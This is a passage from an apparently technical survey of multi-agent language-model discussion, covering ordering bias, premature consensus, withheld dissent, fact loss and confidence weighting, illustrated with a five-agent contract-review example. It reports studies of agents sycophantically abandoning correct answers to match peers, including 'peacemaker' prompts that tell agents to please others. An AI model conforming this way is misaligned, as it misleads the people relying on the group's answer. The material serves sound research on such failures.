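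An auditor can adapt the method of Xu and colleagues to the contract group. The auditor records every agent's private answer, then runs each test question once with D speaking first and once with D speaking last. The comparison uses only questions where D's private answer differs from the majority of A, B and C. If the group adopts D's answer much more often when D speaks first, the order is giving D's guess extra influence. About 45% of questions were usable in Xu and colleagues' experiments. At that rate, 200 questions would leave 90, enough to make a gap like theirs about three times its standard error.

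### Remedies

The most dependable remedy is to collect all answers before any agent reads another's, so that no first speaker can influence the opening vote. The independent worlds of Hashemi and colleagues support this, since their results hardly varied between groups. However, stable results can still be wrong, because copies of one model share mistakes. If D and E answer from the same coin flip, a private vote by all five agents is right 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% when agents speak in a random order and 89.6% when D and E abstain.

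A group that stops there loses any benefit from discussion. It can instead save the private answers and continue with simultaneous rounds, so the auditor can see which agents later changed their answers. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) notes that simultaneous rounds reduce ordering bias but make it harder to combine conflicting or redundant answers. Simultaneous rounds also don't remove the effect of list position, and agents can still follow an early majority from the second round onward.

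Randomizing the speaking order prevents the same agent from always having the advantage, but it doesn't prevent cascades. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders over 20 trials. In the weak-influence worlds of Hashemi and colleagues, each agent saw the songs in a new random order, yet the visible counts still led to herding. For the contract group, random order is better than always starting with D but worse than always starting with A.

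Choosing the best speaking order requires knowing which agent is right or informed. Zhang and colleagues tried to approximate this by putting the answer with the most agreement last, which improved accuracy on logic problems by 0 to 9.2 points, depending on the model. This could backfire in a group with several uninformed agents, because their matching guesses would look like agreement and be placed last, where they have the most influence. Selecting speakers by their evidence would avoid that problem if the evidence can be checked.

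In the Music Lab replication, hiding the tally removed all information about earlier choices, because the agents exchanged nothing else. In a discussion, agents can count the votes themselves by reading the messages, so the software would also have to hide each agent's conclusion.

Agents could also resist more when the evidence is balanced. In the model with 70% accurate signals, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 24.7% to 15.5% if agents keep to their own signal in these cases instead of tossing a coin, and the others know this. When a guesser opens, it falls from 38.7% to 22.8%. Xu and colleagues found some support for selective resistance. When the strong agent spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, but giving the same prompt to the weak agents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. A designer can target the prompt this way only if they can tell A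 from D.

Sharing evidence addresses the cause of cascades more directly. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the signals behind those choices. When the signals are visible, even someone who chooses against their own signal adds it to the shared evidence, so enough contrary evidence will eventually reverse a mistake. Jain and Krishnamurthy likewise propose that agents share their observations until the group's belief is strong enough, and only then switch to giving answers. In the contract group, the software could attach each agent's documents to its first message, as in the HiddenBench tests, before anyone states a conclusion. All five agents could then answer privately.

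## Detecting premature agreement during discussion

Private opening answers keep agents from influencing each other's first votes, but agents can still give in to the group in later rounds. A group reaches premature consensus when it agrees before its members have stated and checked the available evidence. If all five agents in the contract group end on "no", their final answers don't show whether they checked the termination clause together or whether A and B just stopped objecting, so detecting premature consensus requires a record of every round.

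### What to record each round

An agent's public answer can differ from its private one, so the log needs both. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, collect them with two separate calls to the model in each round. Both calls contain the same information, but one asks for the public answer and the other for the private one. For each agent, the log of a round should contain:

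- its private answer from the previous round;
- the majority among the public answers it has just read;
- its new public answer and its new private answer;
- the facts from its documents that it stated;
- any fact or document that reached it for the first time.

Suppose A and B read the clause correctly, C misreads it, and D and E both guess no. The log of the next round might look like this:

| Agent | Private answer before | Majority among the others | Public answer | Private answer after |
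|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
| C | No | Tied | No | No |
| D | No | Tied | No | No |
| E | No | Tied | No | No |

The transcript shows unanimous agreement after one exchange, but the log shows that A still privately answers yes and that B has given up a correct reading. If the list of stated facts is empty, B switched without hearing any evidence.

Adding a private answer to each round raises the number of calls from 20 to 35 for five agents that give an opening answer and then discuss for three rounds. Asking for both answers in one reply would avoid the extra calls, but models then tend to repeat their public answer as the private one. Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that a private answer is what the model really believes, because the wording of the question can affect it.

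The log records what an agent read before it changed its answer, but not whether the reading caused the change. When Hao and colleagues asked agents to reconsider alone, GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12%, and Qwen3-Plus 74%. Of the answers that GPT-4o changed after seeing its peers' answers, 55% also changed when it reconsidered alone. The log therefore needs the same no-peer control as the scripted tests. A parallel copy of each agent can provide it by reconsidering without reading any messages.

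The parallel copies also show whether the exchange improves the group's answer. Across 4,900 questions, a majority of Hao and colleagues' agents was right 77.35% of the time, both after reconsidering alone and after reading each other's reasoning. Reading the reasoning used 57% more text. It corrected 107 group answers that were wrong after reconsidering alone, and made 107 correct ones wrong.

### Disagreement collapse

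Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measure how often a group that starts with a right answer among its members fails to agree on it. They call this disagreement collapse. The rate is

$$\text{collapse rate} = \frac{\text{discussions in } S \text{ that don't end in unanimous agreement on the right answer}}{\text{discussions in } S}$$

where $S$ is the set of discussions in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right.

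This definition is broader than the name suggests, because it also counts groups that still disagree at the end. If A, B, C and D end up answering yes and E still answers no, the majority vote is right but the discussion counts as a collapse. An auditor should therefore report wrong agreements and unresolved disagreements separately.

Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B in five-round discussions of questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. The table shows the collapse rates for groups without a judge.

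| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| Two Llama | 86.4% | 62.1% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 80.4% | 55.3% |
| Three Qwen | 43.4% | 31.7% |
| Three Llama | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 43.3% | 27.5% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 51.6% | 33.3% |

Groups of three do much better, partly because the right answer can start with a majority, whereas two agents who disagree are always split evenly. The groups of two were also slightly less accurate on CommonsenseQA than the better of their two models alone.

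To test whether sycophancy between agents was responsible, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others, from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure repetition. On CommonsenseQA, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. But they prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, so agents that switch often will tend to score high. The correlation suggests that agents who gave up right answers offered few reasons of their own, but it doesn't show that a wish to agree made them switch.

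The scores were lowest in the first round and rose as the discussion went on. Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds. Llama's scores were higher than Qwen's. Agents echoed each other more in single-model groups than in mixed groups.

Yao and colleagues also varied sycophancy directly with eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", told to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to a "peacemaker", told to please the other agents. The worst combinations were mostly peacemakers, and the best often mixed the two types. But the differences were small. Across 45 combinations, the accuracy of two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and the largest gap in any pairing was 5.9 points, on MMLU-Pro. Picking the best of dozens of combinations on the same questions also exaggerates the benefit, since with 1,000 questions the standard error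 of each accuracy is about 1.5 points. The results support avoiding peacemakers more strongly than adding a troublemaker, especially as prompts that make agents resist wrong peers usually make them less open to right ones.

### How withheld dissent can trap a group

Mansuri and colleagues propose a simple model of how a group gets stuck on a wrong answer. There are two possible answers, and each agent has a private answer and a public one. In every round, an agent compares its private answer with the majority of the public answers it sees. If they match, it states its private answer. If they don't, one of two things happens:

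- With probability $c$, the agent withholds its dissent and states the majority answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability $a$, which Mansuri and colleagues call internalization.
- With probability $1-c$, the agent states its own answer.

An agent that states its own answer may also reconsider it, with probability $\rho$ times the share of visible answers that disagree with it. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability $r$. The net correction rate, $g = \rho(2r-1)$, is the rate at which reconsidering leads to the right answer minus the rate at which it leads to the wrong one.

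Now suppose that nearly every agent is wrong, so the few correct agents see only wrong answers. Each withholds and then adopts the wrong answer with probability $ca$. With probability $1-c$, a correct agent speaks up. Doing so wins over some of the others but also exposes the agent to their disagreement, for a net gain of $(1-c)g$. The correct minority grows if $(1-c)g$ is greater than $ca$, which means that the withholding rate must be below

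$$c^* = \frac{g}{g+a}$$

For example, let $\rho = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$. Then $g = 0.6$ and $c^* = 0.6/1.1 \approx 0.55$. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the gain of 0.42 exceeds the loss of 0.15, and the correct minority grows. If they withhold 70% of the time, the gain falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 0.35, so the minority disappears.

In the contract group, A and B face three agents who say no. If A and B withhold independently, the chance that both fall silent in the next round is 0.3², or 9%, at the lower rate and 0.7², or 49%, at the higher rate. If both are silent, C, D and E see no reason to reconsider.

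If uninformed agents guess whenever they reconsider, $r$ is 0.5, so both $g$ and $c^*$ are zero, and discussion can't help a small correct minority prevail even if nobody withholds. D and E can only guess unless A or B gives them a reason to prefer yes. Encouraging dissent is therefore not enough if the dissenters don't also state their evidence.

A high withholding rate does little harm when most agents start out right. Above $c^*$, the model has two stable outcomes, everyone right and nearly everyone wrong, and the share of agents who are right at the start determines which one the group reaches. The formula assumes a very large group in which each agent sees a random sample of at least three others, so it is only a rough guide for five agents.

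### Experiments on withholding

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues built a hidden profile task in which five agents choose the better of two job candidates by counting positive findings. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Between zero and three of the agents also receive enough private findings to identify the stronger candidate on their own. The other agents receive some private findings, but not enough to outweigh the briefing, so 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the agents start out right. In each of three rounds, an agent gives a recommendation and may reveal one private finding.

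They ran 120 such tasks with nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three conditions. Agents were told to answer honestly even if the whole group disagreed, given no extra instruction, or told that the team valued agreement. Withholding rose with the pressure to agree. The gain from discussion, which is the group's accuracy after discussion minus the accuracy of a vote taken beforehand, fell as the estimated withholding rate rose above each group's $c^*$.

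That relationship is only a correlation, so Mansuri and colleagues also fixed the withholding rate by having software rewrite the public answers of four models. When the software changed every public answer to the visible majority, the gain almost vanished. When it made every public answer match the private one, the gain increased only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers had hardly differed to begin with. This experiment shows that visible dissent matters, but also that telling a model to be honest will do little if it has already changed its private answer.

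Reasoning models often had this problem. Turning reasoning off, or to its lowest setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the net correction rate and the gain from discussion in all six models tested, but had no consistent effect on withholding. With reasoning on, agents were usually more likely, and never less likely, to adopt the majority answer privately, which lowers $c^*$.

Reasoning models also mostly revealed findings that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini's groups more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but they used it less well. A designer might therefore get better results by keeping reasoning on and having the software attach each agent's evidence, although Mansuri and colleagues didn't test that combination. Their task required little more than counting, so switching reasoning off could hurt performance much more on a difficult contract.

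The withholding rate can include agents persuaded by new evidence, because it counts every case in which an agent states the majority answer against its own previous private answer. Among reasoning models, the evidence the agents could see supported the majority in most of these cases, so many agents were probably following that evidence. Similarly, $g$ measures how answers changed, regardless of the cause. When Mansuri and colleagues shuffled the record of how much dissent each agent had faced, they found that reconsidering increased in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings.

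The relationship also held on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because real groups recovered when a private clue reached the others and the model doesn't include evidence. An auditor could use $c$ and $a$ to compare two versions of a prompt, but should be wary of using $c^*$ to pass or fail a group. In simulated logs with a withholding rate exactly at $c^*$, the method put the group on the correct side only about half the time.

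### Tracing which facts survive

Logging the facts themselves partly fills this gap. Wan and colleagues used a method called DelibTrace to get their fact-loss results. GPT-5 reduces each issue to at most 15 facts and marks a fact as critical if it could influence a yes-or-no answer to the question. Each agent then receives one of four partial views of the facts and a starting position to argue for.

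The main score is the share of the original facts that at least one agent still states. For example, if eight facts about a contract matter, such as the notice period and its exceptions, and only three appear in the agents' latest messages, the score is 37.5%. The weakest step is probably the choice of critical facts. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 on which facts were critical 77% of the time, and only moderately with each other.

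GPT-4.1 agents discussing news issues lost 72% of critical facts when each could read only its neighbors' messages, and 68% when each could read everyone's. Agents that rewrote their own message three times without reading any others lost 19%, so repeated rewriting explains a fairly small part of the loss.

But the set-up makes such losses likely. After the opening round, each agent's prompt contains its own previous message and the other agents' messages, but not its original facts. Once every message omits a fact, no agent can recover it. The contract group should lose less if the software keeps the pages in A's context, because A can reread them. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly. Its news summaries averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen 3.5 and 146 for Gemini 3.

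The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts were misleading in 65% of the ethical dilemmas and 58% of the news issues. In a separate test, groups gave the wrong judgment 19% of the time on dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with the full background. Lost facts may have caused these errors, but the test doesn't separate their effect from that of peer pressure.

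Agents can keep disagreeing and still lose facts. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents kept more of their different positions but lost nearly as many facts as they did without that instruction. Mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 in one group preserved 60% of critical news facts, close to the 56% average for single-model groups. A log that tracks only votes would not show these losses.

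Agents can also converge because they share a leaning. Wan and colleagues found that the majority after discussion matched the model's direct answer on 59% to 76% of issues, depending on the model and set-up. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports a small test of medical diagnosis in which an agent's confidence in the right disease could rise above any agent's starting level, which averaging the agents' opinions could never produce. A formula that gave each agent a fixed hidden leaning predicted new discussions much better for Llama 3.1 70B, but not on average for Qwen3-32B, and worse for gpt-oss-20b. If D and E both drift towards "no", an auditor should check whether their model gives that answer without discussion.

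### What failed discussions have in common

The largest study of such failures is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 discussions among open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of the 3,543 discussions that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 lasted more than one round. The researchers used GPT-5.4-nano to describe what went wrong in each of these longer discussions, then sorted the descriptions into six broad categories with finer labels within them.

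They then compared failed discussions with 500 successful ones, leaving out the programming tasks:

| Problem found at least once | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

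Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful and failed groups make similar mistakes but differ in whether they correct them. The automatic labels match human judgment fairly well. On 200 failed discussions, they scored 0.84 for agreement with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement.

But the gap between 71% and 20% is poor evidence that premature consensus causes failure, because GPT-5.4-nano received different prompts for failed and successful discussions. It had to explain why the failed groups had failed, but for successful groups it had to identify any errors without being told the outcome. A model told that an answer is wrong can easily describe the agreement before it as premature. Later in the study, another model labeled 304 discussions, half of them successful, without being told any outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between right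 and wrong answers. Some recovery labels also depend on the outcome by definition, since a group that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered.

Fast agreement is often correct. Groups that agreed in the first round, before reading each other's answers, were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds. Much of this difference is probably because groups agree sooner on easy questions. The record of stated facts is more useful than speed for deciding whether an agreement was premature.

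The counts of right and wrong answers don't depend on the labels, and they show that a correct minority rarely wins. In 13.5% of discussions, a minority was right at the start but the group ended up wrong, while in only 5.8% did the group move from a wrong majority to a correct minority's answer. By these figures, a correct minority prevailed about 41% of the time in groups of three and 12% of the time in groups of seven. A lone correct agent usually faces more opponents in a larger group, so this difference doesn't prove that larger groups are more conformist. Discussion still corrected wrong majorities more often (20.7% of discussions) than it overturned right ones (3.6%).

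Agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to who was right. On average, it rose by 10.5 points to 89 out of 100 in discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to 93 in those that ended in a right one. These figures imply that the gap shrank from about nine points in the first round to four in the last, so an auditor who uses confidence at all should record it before the agents talk.

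Access to evidence made the largest difference. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4% when agents could retrieve evidence. Pitre and colleagues tested the same questions with and without retrieval and changed nothing else, so this result, unlike the label counts, supports a causal claim. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning roles or adding a supervisor. For the contract group, this suggests giving D and E the pages before experimenting with the discussion format.

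The labels also show why an auditor should record behavior instead of motives. Pitre and colleagues labeled just one of the 3,211 failures "sycophancy", but they found agents agreeing without checking in 1,053. An auditor can see in a transcript that B switched to no without citing a reason, but can't easily tell whether B did so to please D.

### Early-warning signs

New errors were most common in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers. Pitre and colleagues also found that after a premature consensus, groups were 1.6 times as likely as comparable groups to ignore a correction and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result. Ignored corrections sometimes preceded premature consensus too. A hard question could lead to both problems, so these patterns don't show that preventing early agreement would prevent the later errors.

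Pitre and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict problems one round in advance, using the 304 discussions labeled without knowledge of the outcome. The model uses 40 measurements of how answers and stated confidence change, such as the size of the majority and the number of agents that have switched answers, but not the text of the messages. The table compares its accuracy with that of never giving a warning.

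| Predicted problem | Never warning | Early-warning model |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 56% | 66% |
| Disagreement left unresolved | 55% | 58% |
| No recovery after an "unknown" answer | 69% | 89% |

The model caught 69% of cases of premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings were correct. In 100 similar discussions, it would give about 50 warnings, of which 30 would be correct, and miss 14 cases. The labels are uncertain, since two rounds of labeling agreed on only 81% of discussions. A much simpler model that used only the round number and the number of different answers ranked rounds by risk nearly as well (0.70 compared with 0.75, where 0.5 is chance).

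A more serious limitation is that the model predicts the premature-consensus label rather than whether the group's answer will be wrong. Discussions with that label were about as likely to end right as wrong, so a warning is little help in predicting whether the group is about to make a mistake. Pitre and colleagues also didn't test whether acting on a warning improves accuracy.

The third prediction, the most relevant to uninformed agents, covers an agent that answers "unknown" and later either does so again or copies another agent's answer without engaging with the evidence. D would fit this description if it abstained in the opening round and then voted no because E did. A rule that warns whenever an agent abstains worked about as well as the statistical model, with 74% of its warnings correct and 92% of cases caught. But a designer may want D to keep abstaining, so the warning should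 lead to a check of D's documents rather than pressure on D to answer.

The round log allows two further checks without any training. The software can pause the discussion when all five agents agree but none has quoted the clause, and it can flag an agent that changes its answer without receiving a new fact. Either check would have caught the example at the start of this section, where B switched to no and the group became unanimous. Nobody seems to have measured how often such rules would interrupt a sound agreement, so a designer should first run them on recorded discussions with known answers.

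## Limiting participation by confidence and track record

Checks on the round log only work once a discussion has started. A designer can also limit participation beforehand, most often by confidence, an estimate of how likely an agent is to be right. The designer can use a confidence score to decide whether an agent votes, how much weight the other agents give to what it says, or whether the group holds a discussion. A score that is good enough for one of these decisions may not be for another.

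### Voting only with a good record

*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models agents that learn how reliable they are and abstain from voting unless they are confident of doing better than chance. Each agent $i$ has a fixed but unknown probability $p_i$ of being right. Before the vote, it answers a series of practice questions and learns after each one whether it was right.

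The agent's belief about $p_i$ is a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A right answer adds one to $\alpha$ and a wrong answer adds one to $\beta$. An agent that starts from Beta(1,1) considers every value of $p_i$ equally likely. Its confidence is the probability that $p_i$ is above one half, and it votes only if this exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

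$$C_i = P(p_i > 0.5) > \tau$$

Suppose an agent gets three practice questions right and two wrong, which updates its distribution from Beta(1,1) to Beta(4,3). When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are whole numbers, $C_i$ equals the chance of at most $\alpha - 1$ heads in $\alpha + \beta - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. In this example, that is the chance of at most three heads in six tosses, or $42/64 \approx 0.656$. The agent votes if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75.

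The table applies this rule to the contract group after 19 practice questions. A, B and C practice with the pages. D and E practice without them, and each flips a separate coin. Another coin flip breaks any tie.

| Threshold | Right answers needed | Chance that A votes | Chance that D votes | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
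| 0.75 | 12 | 97.7% | 18.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 13 | 93.2% | 8.4% | 86.8% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 83.7% | 3.2% | 85.2% |
| 0.99 | 15 | 67.3% | 1.0% | 81.8% |

The best thresholds recover more than half of the gap between 82.4% and the 89.6% that the group would reach if only D and E abstained. Stricter thresholds make too many informed agents abstain, and at 0.99 the group does worse than with no rule. Karge found the same pattern in simulations of 50 agents, where half were right 75% of the time and half were right 35% of the time. Abstention helped until the threshold exceeded what even the better agents could usually demonstrate. It also helped when the agents' starting counts were misleading, so that good agents began as pessimists and bad ones as optimists.

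Karge also proves a minimum for the group's accuracy. If $v_i$ is the chance that agent $i$ votes and there are $T-1$ practice questions, the majority is right with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,v_i\right)^2}{2\sum_i \left[(T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\right]}\right)$$

The sum in the numerator is the right answer's expected lead in votes. For the contract group at a threshold of 0.9, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only about 3%, while the actual accuracy is 86.8%. The group would need more than 400 agents in the same proportions for the guarantee to reach 95%. The result is more useful as an extension of the jury theorem. It shows that accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as average reliability stays above one half by some fixed margin and competent agents always have some minimum chance of voting.

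The proof assumes that agents answer independently, but copies of one model often don't. Karge leaves correlated agents and tests with language models to future work. The rule does let D abstain without the reasoning behind the swing voter's curse, which requires working out when its vote would matter.

### What a track record misses

In this model, $p_i$ is an average over all questions of a given kind. The rule worked for the contract group because D and E had also practiced without the pages, so their records reflected that disadvantage. In a working system, the agents without evidence may change from one question to the next.

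Suppose document search gives the pages to three of the five agents, chosen at random for each question. Each agent then has the pages 60% of the time, and its long-run accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. After enough practice, all five pass any threshold below 1, and the group is right 82.4% of the time, the same as with no rule. An agent with an excellent record can still lack information on the current question, and its record may make its guess more persuasive, as the BenchForm results suggest.

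The designer therefore needs a signal about the current answer. The agent can state how sure it is, or software can compute a score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Neither separates right answers from wrong ones very well. In Hao and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence averaged 99.5 out of 100 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones. The probability-based scores averaged 91.7 and 87.1, but they varied too much within each group for the difference to be of much use.

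Higher confidence scores can even accompany lower accuracy. When Ji's agents judged whether a text supported a claim, answers with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time. A rule that admitted only the most confident answers would have selected a slightly less accurate set. Ji also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.54 in the first round and 0.61 in the second, where 0.5 is chance.

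*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Ministral agents debating difficult arithmetic problems had an average confidence of 98.1 and an accuracy of 14.4%. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was also consistently smaller after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. This is another reason to record confidence before the discussion.

Confidence may depend more on whether an answer fits what the agent already believes than on whether it is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how well confidence predicted correctness in judges who had heard a debate. AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89 among the judges the paper calls grounded, but 0.10 to 0.37 among those it calls erroneous, who tended to be less confident when they were right. Overall, agreeing with the view the experiment had induced added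 10 points of confidence, while being right added only 3.5. An agent that holds a superseded draft of the contract might likewise be most confident when it is wrong.

None of these experiments compared agents that had the relevant documents with agents that lacked them. D might report low confidence when it has no pages, since that is easier to notice than a reasoning error. But models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that this would depend on the model.

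### Weighing messages by confidence

A less drastic option is to let every agent speak and show the others how confident each one is. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested this in debates between GPT-4o-mini and either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Every message included a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Lin and Hooi prompted the agents to pay attention to it. If the two agents still disagreed after an opening round and two rounds of debate, the more confident agent's answer became the final answer.

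Because models tend to be overconfident, Lin and Hooi also calibrated the scores, adjusting them so that answers given a score of 70 are right about 70% of the time. Platt scaling, which worked most reliably, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores from separate questions with known answers. The table shows accuracy when the agents stated their own scores, which were then calibrated. BIGGSM and MATH are mathematics tests, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

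| GPT-4o-mini's partner | Test | Better agent alone | Debate without scores | Debate with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
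| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

Scores improved the debate in all eight cases, although Phi-4 alone still did best on BIGGSM. Part of the gain comes from the final decision, because the debates without scores settled any remaining disagreement at random. But the individual agents also improved. Llama's own final answers on MMLU were right 83.1% of the time with scores and 76.7% without them.

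Without calibration, the agent with the higher confidence score can be the one that is wrong. Lin and Hooi tested this in debates with Phi-4 on MMLU, using cases where the two agents had different answers and different probability-based scores, and one agent was right. The right agent had the higher raw score 61% of the time in the opening round, but only 27% of the time after one exchange. Calibration raised these figures to 67% and 57%, and raised the group's accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%. In some other settings, leaving out calibration made little difference.

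Calibration has the same weakness as a track record. If a designer fits D's calibration curve on questions for which D had the pages, the curve will convert D's raw scores into probabilities that are too high when D doesn't have the pages.

Visible scores may help only on certain tasks. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) reran Lin and Hooi's method with pairs of open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The method beat the better agent alone by about 4 points on MMLU, but did 3 to 8 points worse than that agent on yes-or-no reading questions, two tests of identifying a writer's stance, and one of detecting hate speech. Debate without scores produced nearly the same gains and losses, so in these tests the scores made little difference, and whether the agents debated at all mattered more.

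Elahi and colleagues also measured how much agents' agreement should raise their combined confidence. If two independent agents are each 80% confident in the same answer, adding their log-odds, as the optimal voting weights do, gives a combined probability of about 94%. Elahi and colleagues multiplied the total log-odds by a factor chosen to fit real debates. The best factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which lowers the combined probability in the example from 94% to 86%. At that median, two agreeing agents counted as roughly 1.3 independent ones. If D has just repeated A's reading, even 0.65 is too high, because D adds no evidence and the factor should be 0.5. The correction makes the reported confidence more accurate but doesn't change which answer wins.

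### Training agents to use confidence

Showing agents a score doesn't ensure that they use it well. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both to state accurate confidence and to take account of other agents' confidence. For an answer with confidence $w$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the confidence part of the reward is proportional to

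$$z \log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs about 22 times as much as one given with 10% confidence. A second reward for right answers encourages agents to revise well after reading the others.

Zhu and colleagues argue for this using a simplified model of debate in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one whenever it hears that answer. If the agents are identical, the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so debate neither helps nor hurts on average. They prove that if each agent instead adds the speaker's confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be right. For example, if 60% of the answers are right and have an average confidence of 8 out of 10,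 while wrong answers average 6, the right answer receives 4.8/(4.8 + 2.4) = 67% of the new weight. If the two confidence levels were swapped, its share would be only 53%, and the expected belief in it would fall over the rounds.

The trained groups of five beat ordinary debate on all eight test sets with both models. A majority vote without any debate was a harder baseline to beat. On MMLU, the trained group scored 76.9% against the vote's 76.4% with Qwen, and 72.0% against 71.1% with Llama. The largest gain was on GPQA with Llama, from 29.0% to 35.2%. But agents that Zhu and colleagues had trained only to pick the best answer, with no reward for accurate confidence, reached 35.0% on that test starting from a more varied set of first answers. On some other tests, the confidence reward seemed to matter more.

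Both the theorem and the training depend on agents being more confident when they are correct. All five agents in these experiments saw the same question and had no private documents, so the training gave them no practice at lowering their confidence when a page was missing. A designer could add such cases to the training, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Confident agreement on errors

Visible confidence could also help an error spread. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. Each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. A model that gave in usually became considerably more confident afterwards, and a model that defended its answer didn't lose confidence. If D opened with a confident guess and persuaded A, A might then repeat the guess to B with more confidence than it had in its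 own reading.

Discussion also corrected confident mistakes in those debates. In 577 cases, the first speaker initially gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and then changed to the right one. However, both models had the same information, so the opponent could find the mistake by reasoning, which an opponent in D's position could not do.

Wu and colleagues warned that visible confidence scores might speed up agreement at the risk of "overconfidence cascades". They tested this by hiding or showing the scores in groups that solved logic puzzles, and found no statistically significant effect on accuracy or agreement. The estimated effect on accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so a modest effect is still possible. Lin and Hooi did see more agreement, by about 11% on MMLU in the debates with Llama, and agreement on right answers also increased in most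 of their settings. Visible confidence therefore doesn't always cause cascades, but the agents in these studies all had the same evidence.

### Discussing only uncertain cases

The third use of confidence is to decide whether to have a discussion. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested this by having models classify whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or is unrelated. A manager running Gemini 2.5 Flash first gives a probability for each label. If the highest is above a threshold, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, two debaters argue for the two likeliest labels over two rounds, and a judge running Gemini 2.5 Pro decides.

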